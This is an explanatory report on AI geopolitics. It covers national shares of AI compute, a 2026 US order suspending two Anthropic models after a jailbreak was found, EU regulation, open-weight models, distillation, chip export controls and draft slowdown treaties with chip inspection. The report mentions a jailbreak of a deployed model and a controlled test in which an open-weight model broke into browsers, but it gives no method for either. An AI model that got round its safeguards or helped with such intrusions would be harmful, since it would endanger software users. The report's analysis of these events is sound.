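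Hiring software could provide a better test. Suppose that after December 2027 European employers stop adopting AI to sort applications, while American employers continue and European offices keep adopting AI for other work. The AI Act would then be a likely cause, because a general European reluctance to use AI would have slowed adoption for other work too. If use of hiring software instead kept rising at the same rate in both places, the different rules would not have made adoption diverge, at least in hiring. Until such evidence exists, a scenario for 2030 should give each jurisdiction its own rules without assuming that strict rules lead to low use.

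## How unevenly are AI compute and AI use distributed?

The US has about seven times as much AI compute as China and roughly fourteen times as much as Europe. AI use is much less concentrated, because someone in Singapore can use a model that runs in Virginia. A scenario writer therefore can't infer a country's AI use from the number of chips it has, although a severe chip shortage could change that.

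### Several ways to count China's share

Most of the available figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. In October 2026 it launched a database of AI chip imports. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records show where they go next. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, this method puts 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 in the US and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

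The American lead is growing. The US took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何映辰, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the database. China has a larger share by number of AI chips, about 18% of the world total, because it relies more on less powerful chips.

Counting compute by owner gives a different distribution. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%, and Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little because they rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates how much compute the leading developers use.

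The United Nations panel's figures, 75% for the US and 15% for China, match Epoch AI's older count of large computer clusters, from May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that this dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, though the dataset's compilers thought the split between countries was broadly representative.

| What the estimate counts | China's share |
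|---|---|
| Number of AI chips, by location | about 18% |
| Performance of known large clusters, by location, May 2025 | 15% |
| Electrical power of AI chips, by owner | about 11% |
| Performance of chips delivered since 2022, by location | about 10% |
| Performance of AI chips, by owner, end of 2025 | just over 5% |

A scenario that gives China "10% of world compute" and another that gives it 5% may therefore agree completely about the facts.

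Smuggling explains some of the spread, because the count by owner leaves it out. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of resale inside China. The median estimate through 2025 was the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. (The H100 is an American AI chip that analysts use as a standard unit.)

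Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, so the world total is about 20 million. China's official 5% share is therefore about 1 million. If the world total already includes the smuggled chips under other owners, counting them as China's would raise its share to about 8%, or between 6% and 13% across the range of smuggling estimates.

### Gigawatts and H100s

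Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts, the electrical power that the chips need. It notes that China's share, counted by who owns the chips, is about 11% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

Chinese companies own 11% of the world's AI chips, measured by power, and do 5% of the computing, while everyone else owns 89% and does 95%. A gigawatt of Chinese-owned chips therefore does a little over 40% of the work of a gigawatt elsewhere.

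An official planning power stations needs the figure in gigawatts. H100-equivalents are better for estimating how large a model China could train, because gigawatts would give an answer more than double the correct one. The choice of unit hardly matters for comparing Europe with the US, since both mostly use the same chips.

H100-equivalents are also only a rough measure. Two chips can differ much more in how well they run a finished model than their raw speeds suggest, so Bogaart and colleagues describe a separate index for running models. A scenario about office automation would ideally use that kind of index, because offices run models and rarely train them.

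### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity. They used satellite images of its cooling units to estimate the site's electrical power from the units' size and number, and used Huawei's sales over time to judge which chips were inside.

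Researchers found about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B in operation at the Horinger site. A 910C performs about 76% as well as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 perform about 2.5 times as well as an H100. In total, the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

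The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 3% to 12% of the figure for Colossus 2, the American site, if that figure is held fixed.

The gap between these two sites is about twice the gap between the two countries, so it is a poor guide to national totals. It is more relevant to training a single very large model, which is easier with many chips in one place. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

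Horinger's forecast growth also depends on the unit used. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) forecasts that the power of the site's computing equipment will double from 170 MW now to 351 MW in early 2028, but that its computing capacity will rise by only about three-quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

### How Chinese companies get compute

American export rules limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, but the US now licenses some exports of Nvidia's H200. According to IFP, an American think tank, applicants must certify that their sales to China won't reduce the supply for US customers, for example by lengthening delivery times. The rule includes no method for officials to check this. IFP calculates that if all the exports under discussion went ahead, they would give Chinese AI developers about four times as much computing power as China could make domestically in a year.

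Beijing also restricts China's imports of American AI chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. The Chinese government had let some through but had not approved large-scale imports. A scenario that treats China's share of compute as purely a result of American policy would therefore miss the effect of Beijing's own decisions.

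Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. They will have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a forecast in the South China Morning Post reported by ServerNews (2026) in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The 2026 figure is about equal to the compute that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025, but the count by owner does not include these rented chips in China's share.

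Since 19 November 2026, the US has tried to control this route by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The forecast of 2.8 million dates from October, so it doesn't account for this requirement. How far the figure falls will depend on how many licences the US grants and whether it can find out who is renting the chips.

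China's own chips can't yet fill the gap. Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI says Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

Huawei's chips are still useful to Chinese developers. DeepSeek, one of the best known, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). It also reportedly plans to order more chips for a one-gigawatt data centre than Huawei could supply from existing stock (The Next Web, *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). Handling traffic only involves running a finished model, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek could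 train its next frontier model on Huawei chips alone.

Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeds supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. A country that loses access to American chips in 2026 would therefore struggle to replace them with Chinese ones, so a scenario in which it aligns with China instead needs to specify where its chips come from.

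### Europe could grow tenfold and stay at 5%

Europe 2031, a scenario of European decline, includes a compute forecast in which worldwide AI data centre capacity grows from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. The table converts the forecast's shares of that capacity into gigawatts. The current American share of 80% comes from the scenario's summary, and the 4% for other countries is the remainder, so both are approximate.

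| | Start of 2026 | 2031 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 24 GW (80%) | 252 GW (68%) | 10 times |
| China | 3.3 GW (11%) | 56 GW (15%) | 17 times |
| Europe | 1.5 GW (5%) | 21 GW (just over 5%) | 14 times |
| Other countries | 1.2 GW (4%) | 41 GW (11%) | 34 times |
| World | 30 GW | 370 GW | 12 times |

A region's share changes only if it grows faster or slower than the world:

new share = old share × (region's growth ÷ world's growth)

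For Europe, that is 5% × (14 ÷ 12.3), or about 5.7%. Europe's capacity would grow fourteenfold, but its share would hardly change. It would need 18.5 GW in 2031 just to keep its 5%, so most of its new data centres would only stop its share from falling.

Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 before it falls again, so a scenario set in 2028 would make Europe look stronger than one set in 2031. Capacity is also uneven within Europe. France has 37% of it by 2031, and Norway and Germany have 9% each.

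### How far to trust the forecast

Europe 2031 bases its world total on an earlier AI Futures Project estimate of 435 GW by 2030. It lowered that figure to 370 GW because it expects growth to slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of ASML's machines. It checked the new total against the number of machines. About 700 of them could in theory produce chips using 780–870 GW from 2026 onwards, so 370 GW would take less than half of that capacity.

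The timing of the slowdown is uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. If growth stays high for longer, the total could exceed 370 GW, and Europe would need more than 18.5 GW to hold its share.

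The European figure comes from a list of existing and announced AI data centres, some of which may never open. If Europe has 2 GW at the end of 2026, as the forecast expects, and completes only half of the 19 GW planned after that, it would have 11.5 GW in 2031. Its share would be about 3% if the chips meant for the unfinished centres went elsewhere and the world total stayed the same. The European figure could also be too low, because the list omits unannounced projects and may miss AI chips in ordinary data centres.

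The estimate for other countries relies more heavily on future announcements. Europe 2031 lists plans for almost 24 GW in six of them:

- the UAE: 5 GW
- India: 5 GW
- South Korea: 4 GW
- Canada: 3.6 GW
- Saudi Arabia: 3.5 GW
- Brazil: 2.5 GW

Even if all of these open, reaching 41 GW would require another 17 GW. Europe 2031 mentions sites in Australia, Malaysia and Japan, but those it describes have capacities in the hundreds of megawatts.

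China's 15% comes from the AI Futures Project's unpublished work. It is a share of power, so if Chinese chips stay as inefficient relative to others as they are now, China would do only about 7% of the world's AI computing in 2031. The forecast calculates the US share as the remainder, so any error in the shares for China, Europe or the Gulf changes the US share too. The forecast fall in the US share from 80% to 68% also conflicts with the latest import data, in which the US is taking a growing share of new compute, though the two sources use different units.

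Europe 2031 includes a more ambitious alternative in which Europe reaches 15% of the world total by 2031, or about 56 GW. It assumes that chip factories are already working near their limit, so Europe's extra capacity would come at the expense of other regions, mostly the US. Most of that capacity would open only in 2030 or 2031, even if Europe had decided on it in 2026. I find the forecast's exact shares less useful than its arithmetic, which shows that to gain share, a region has to start years in advance and grow faster than a world total that is itself rising about twelvefold.

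### Does AI use follow compute?

The number of people who use AI in a country can't be proportional to the compute there. The US has about 4% of the world's people and 72% of its AI compute, so its share of compute is 18 times its share of population. By the Microsoft estimate described earlier, 15% of working-age people worldwide used AI in 2025. If use were proportional to compute, the figure for the US would be 18 times that, or 270%.

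The UAE and Singapore are even clearer examples. In both, 59% of working-age people used AI in 2025, about four times the world average. Yet Europe 2031's figures leave about 4% of compute for all countries outside the US, China and Europe combined. Epoch's import data leave more, but still at most 18% for all countries other than the US and China. The UAE's planned 5 GW of data centres may raise its share, but its people were already using AI widely without them.

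Europe also trails the US much further in AI compute than in AI use. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) put Europe's share of AI compute at 5% and called its adoption mixed but probably somewhat behind that of the US. They also found low adoption in European industry. These findings are a year old, but the gap in use they describe seems much smaller than the roughly fourteenfold gap in compute.

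According to GO-Science, about one in four British firms use AI, which shows that a country can have moderate business use with little compute. This figure isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's 15%, which counts people rather than companies. A company may count as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or the company has automated most of its customer service.

All these numbers are a weak measure of how much AI people use. A programmer who keeps twenty AI agents running all day counts as one user, and so does a student who asks a chatbot one question a week. If American users are much more like the programmer than users elsewhere are, AI work per country could follow compute more closely than user counts do. Developers also spend much of their compute on research and training, which serves no customer directly.

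Revenue is another rough measure of heavy use. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, which is close to the ratio of Chinese to American compute. This doesn't mean Chinese people and firms use a tenth as much AI, because Chinese companies also make money from AI indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell to customers in many countries.

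If compute ran short, a country's AI use could start to depend on how much compute it has within its borders. A cloud company with spare chips has good reason to sell to customers abroad. In a shortage, the company or its government has to choose whom to supply, and early signs suggest that domestic customers come first. The American rule on H200s protects supply for US customers, and Huawei has put its Chinese buyers ahead of foreign ones. A scenario can therefore set each country's AI use with little regard to its data centres, unless the scenario includes a long compute shortage.

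### Who can train, who can ration and who benefits

Training frontier models takes a lot of compute, and most governments and companies already can't afford it. Compute matters less for staying close behind the frontier. China has about a seventh of America's compute, yet leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind closed ones on cyber tests. Better training data can also replace some compute. The small model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

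A country's ability to ration compute depends partly on its share, but also on who makes the chips and who owns the data centres. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so even the US depends on a foreign supplier. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to disruptions in the chip supply. When a foreign company owns a data centre, the host country's government and the government of the company's home country may both have some power over it.

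Companies in the AI supply chain can be based in one country and operate in another. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but activity in Switzerland to only one. They link Vietnam's companies to one position and activity in Vietnam to four. They stress that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control. For example, counting compute by location would add an American company's data centre in France to France's share, although the French government couldn't fully direct it in a crisis.

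Compute shares are a much weaker guide to who gains or suffers from AI. A clinic in a country with no AI data centres could save lives with a rented model, though some of what it pays would go to the foreign owner of the chips. Harm can cross borders just as easily. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. At that price, both the attacker and the victims could live in countries with little compute.

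Countries with a larger share of AI compute do not necessarily regulate AI more. The US hosts most of the world's AI compute, but its federal government has no general power to order a model off the market. The EU has that power, though it hosts only a small share of the compute.

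## How does one government's decision change AI elsewhere?

A government can change within hours which AI models people in other countries can use. The US did this in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models. EU rules can also change products sold outside Europe, but usually over years, and limits on the sale of chipmaking machines can take even longer to have an effect.

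Because one government's decision can affect AI elsewhere, two jurisdictions can be in different regimes without being independent of each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that the US restricts foreign access to its best models. The EU has a 90% chance of lacking a frontier model if the US restricts access and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which makes 50% overall. A scenario writer who treated the two outcomes as independent would give a 25% chance to a world where the US restricts access and the EU has a frontier model. The correct figure is 50% × 10%, or 5%.

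### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, which could use it to defend software under the Project Glasswing programme.

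Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. From then on, it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, also kept an earlier preview of Mythos.

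Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the letter. Amazon researchers had found one for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. The administration said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful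 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

### Was the order justified?

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It said that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over what it called a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop all new frontier releases if the same standard applied to every developer. It later found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws.

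If those tests are right, the order did little to limit foreign attackers, who could have used Kimi K2.7 instead. But the tests covered only one jailbreak, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find broader ones. The company had also spent months warning people about how well Mythos could hack. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

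The breadth of the order is harder to defend. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, he applied it to foreigners from everywhere, so Canadians and Danes lost access too.

Lawyers also doubt that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks it. On 23 June, an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week later,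 so a court may never settle the question.

Whether remote access counts as an export matters for scenarios because it determines how quickly Washington could issue a similar order again. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to. If a court decided that remote access isn't an export, a president might have to wait for Congress to pass a law, which would give foreign users months of warning.

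### Who got access back

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Customers worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide | Approved US organisations |
| By 10 September | Customers worldwide | Also ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

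The European Commission reacted on the first weekend. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the security risks a shared challenge and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that Europe was an economic opportunity for its partners, not a security risk (Xinhua, 2026, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*). Neither statement included a threat of retaliation.

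On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American companies and agencies, which he could change at any time. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on procedures for future models, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Lutnick said his department could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

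Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations still had to wait for Mythos 5, even though the formal control had ended, because Anthropic was coordinating informally with the government on which partners could have it.

ENISA's wait was especially long. Constantin reported that the order had cut off the agency's access, but Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official said after a meeting on 29 May that the agency did not yet have active access. The order therefore probably interrupted negotiations, not work in progress. The negotiations took more than three months and the order was in force for 18 days of that time, so it can't explain the whole delay. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes months of argument over the nature and scope of the access. When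 ENISA began testing Mythos 5, Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get.

### A rule for foreigners that also hit Americans

Access to a frontier model can now change from one day to the next depending on nationality. A scenario that gives each country one access score per year would miss an 18-day interruption, even though it would disrupt a company that had built its customer service on Fable 5. Even a short interruption can have lasting effects if foreign customers start to keep a second supplier in case it happens again.

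In practice, nobody had access for the first two weeks, and from 26 June access to Mythos 5 depended on the user's organisation, not their nationality. Lutnick's exemption covered foreign employees of the listed organisations, so a French engineer at a listed American bank could use the model, but one at a bank in Paris could not. Americans at unlisted companies also had to wait. A scenario that gave the whole US a single level of access would have been wrong about most American firms that week.

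The order hurt the American market because American and foreign users were hard to separate. Many American companies employ foreigners, and many had connected the models to internal tools that automatically pass on requests without recording who made them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. The critic Gary Marcus warned that Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies might return to China, the country the order was supposed to hold back.

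The next such order might do less damage at home. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and which of their tools call the restricted models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic now offers a successor, Mythos 5.2, to organisations it has vetted, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If developers and their customers build these checks, the US government could cut off foreigners while Americans carry on working. American companies would then have less reason to protest, and the restriction could last much longer than 18 days.

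The settlement also changed the product for users worldwide. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding. Programmers in Europe got the stricter filter too, although no European authority had asked for it. The company also promised to give the US government early access to future models and their safeguards before broad release. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. If this becomes routine, people in every country will get new American models only after the US government has examined them.

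Within three weeks, the order reduced access for everyone, then favoured approved American organisations, and finally left users around the world with the same stricter version of Fable 5. Regimes diverged for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5.

### European rules and global products

When the EU regulates a product, the company that sells it can make a separate European version or change the product everywhere. If a separate version would cost more, the company will usually change the product everywhere, and the EU in effect sets the standard for people in other countries. This is known as the Brussels effect. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU made them compulsory. The EU adopted that law in 2022, and Apple released its first USB-C iPhone in 2023, more than a year before the deadline.

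Making two versions of an AI service is easier than making two versions of a phone. A developer can turn off a feature for European accounts and leave it on elsewhere, but retraining a large model for one market is much more expensive. Rules on how a model is made, such as requirements to test it for dangerous abilities, are therefore more likely to spread than rules on how it is used. For example, an employer in Ohio that hires only Americans can ignore the EU's coming rules on hiring software.

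A company can also keep its AI models out of Europe. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest models there, citing legal uncertainty. A strict European rule can therefore make Europe and the US more alike if developers follow it everywhere, or less alike, in access as well as in law, if they hold back their European launches.

Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. They expect countries to keep control of what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure, and to cooperate only where this brings clear economic benefits. Their model describes the choices companies and regulators face but doesn't measure how often they make each one. They also wrote before the Commission could fine a developer,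 so they couldn't see how companies would react.

ENISA's access to Mythos 5 may be an early sign of European leverage. A Commission spokesperson said in the spring that the EU would use its new powers from August to get the model if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The powers began on 2 August, and ENISA was testing the model by 10 September. But the Commission hasn't said whether legal pressure secured that access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Even if it did, letting one agency test the model doesn't make it available to a hospital in Lyon.

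### Open-weight models

People in other countries can get an open-weight model within hours of its release. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Microsoft was offering it to cloud customers nine days later. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot service at the end of the month, but Italians could still download the weights and run the model on other computers.

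Some effects of Chinese regulation spread with R1's weights. Wherever it was used, the model avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, probably because of China's rules on what AI may say. The American company Perplexity did not need permission from anyone in China to retrain the model to answer such questions, and it released its version in February 2025, about a month after R1 came out.

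Open-weight models usually make countries more alike in the models they can get, and they limit what a restriction on closed models can achieve. If leading open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tests, a US order that barred foreigners from a new closed model for a year would deny them its level of hacking ability for only about the first half of the year. After that, they could get similar ability from an open model. Americans would have better models by then, but foreigners would be only months behind.

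The US government has less control over this channel because many leading open models are Chinese. Isaac Harris, who runs a nonprofit on AI and national security, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how the administration would handle Chinese models in the American market that are equally dangerous but have fewer safeguards.

### Training on another model's answers

A developer can copy some of a model's ability without having its weights. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is called distillation, and it is often cheaper than teaching a model the same skills from scratch because the first developer has already paid to find out what good answers look like.

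In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with answers generated with the help of its R1 model. Two of the six were built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, so they combined an American model with reasoning skills learned from a Chinese one.

Extracting a model's abilities by systematically querying it is disputed when the model is closed and its owner doesn't allow it. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models, according to a Harvard Law Review essay. The essay suggests that the Commerce Department might defend the June order by arguing that if a foreign company can copy a model by asking it questions, letting the company ask questions is much like exporting the model. It finds this argument legally weak because existing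 rules don't treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as releasing it.

Distillation makes countries more alike in capability. This probably takes weeks or months, since the copying developer has to gather answers and then train on them. But distillation also gives governments and companies a reason to restrict foreign access, which makes countries less alike.

If some Chinese developers keep up partly by training on American models' answers (distillation), a long and well-enforced ban on foreign access to those models would slow them down and lengthen the four-to-seven-month lag in open-weight models. A scenario writer who assumed a year-long ban but kept the lag fixed would underestimate the ban's effect. The size of the error depends on how much recent Chinese progress comes from distillation, which outsiders can't easily measure, and on whether developers could still reach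 the models through companies in other countries.

### Chipmaking machines

A chokepoint is a product that many companies need and very few can make. Whoever controls one can affect AI even in countries they have no other dealings with. The best-known example is ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. The first Trump administration lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch let the licence expire in 2019. In 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for some of ASML's older machines, a few weeks after Japan restricted its own exports of chipmaking equipment. By changing Dutch policy, American pressure limited the chips that Chinese AI developers could buy at home.

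The effect built up slowly because Chinese factories kept the machines they already had. In 2023 SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, used older machines to make a fairly advanced phone chip for Huawei by printing the finest layers in several passes. This method is slower and tends to produce more faulty chips. Seven years after the Dutch licence expired, Huawei still produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia, partly because of the missing machines and partly because American controls limit its access to memory chips and foreign factories.

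These controls made China's compute less like other countries', but brought Dutch and Japanese export rules closer to American ones. Their effects would also be slow to reverse, because new chip factories take years to build. If the Dutch government approved EUV sales tomorrow, Chinese developers might not have many chips from the new machines until around 2030. By contrast, Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after Lutnick withdrew his order.

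## What happens to a slowdown that only some countries adopt?

If only the leading country slows its AI development, the world gains roughly as much time as that country's lead. After that, whoever kept going takes the lead, unless they can't get enough chips or have their own reasons to slow down. A scenario with one speed of AI progress for the whole world leaves out this problem, because a government in it can slow global progress whatever other governments do.

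### A deal between the US and China

The most detailed slowdown scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the team behind *AI 2027* published in July 2026. In it, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way), which then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team recommends this deal, which it calls Plan A, but does not expect it to happen. It predicts only what would follow from the deal.

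Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two countries would check on each other. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could order them to supply only licensed customers, and both could send inspectors. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would help locate many of the others. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would then go to sites that the other side can inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to get ready.

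In hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the whole world stops training new models while the US and China negotiate. Training resumes on the condition that every frontier company publishes its algorithms. The two countries raise a ceiling on AI capability together, and in the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human experts. They spend the following years using AI at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

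The deal has to balance the countries' economic growth as well as their AI capabilities. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and the US could crush China. The countries in the scenario therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them monitor.

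### Other countries in Plan A

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the US and China sign first, and countries with major AI programmes or an important place in the chip supply chain join later. Alexander describes these countries as observers who don't really have a vote. They follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He calls including them a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI.

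A country that refused to join would presumably get no new AI chips, because the factories would sell only to licensed customers. It could keep using its existing chips, but these would fall further behind every year.

The US and China together host about 82% of the world's AI compute, so they can't meet the inspection target of 98.5% without including data centres elsewhere. That doesn't fit well with the claim that other countries hardly matter. American companies own many of those data centres, which gives the US government some power over them. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU have their own interests and leverage. He expects them to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. The Dutch government, for instance, could demand major concessions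 for helping to control ASML's machines.

Many of these governments already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI whose members include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the EU. Thirty-five countries signed its declaration on AI opportunity in June 2026, according to The National (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US official who presented it, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A slowdown based on chip controls would need much the same group of countries to take nearly the opposite approach.

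### Draft treaties to halt superintelligence

Some researchers want to stop work on superintelligence until it is safe, with no target date. Their draft treaties give outsiders even less choice than Plan A does. In one draft, a coalition led by the US and China would keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment away from states that hadn't signed. If there was credible evidence that any state, signatory or not, was building superintelligence, members could act against it, up to disabling its data centres.

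Members would also have to move their own chips into declared data centres. An unmonitored building could hold at most the equivalent of 16 H100s, which would need about 2,000 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, among the largest so far. A limit that low leaves a wide margin in case better algorithms reduce the computing power needed, but it would also cover university clusters that pose no danger today.

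A treaty like this does not allow partial adoption. This removes most of the risk that a non-member country overtakes the members, but it adds a risk of armed conflict over a data centre in a country that never agreed to the rules.

### Who would decide?

Plan A specifies how to inspect a data centre much more precisely than who decides what may run in it. If countries disagree about whether a training method is safe, a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, decides. Critics object that the plan's main deterrent is so drastic that two rivals can't be expected to sign on those terms. This deterrent, called mutually assured compute destruction, makes each country's data centres vulnerable to the other. For example, Chinese data centres might be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

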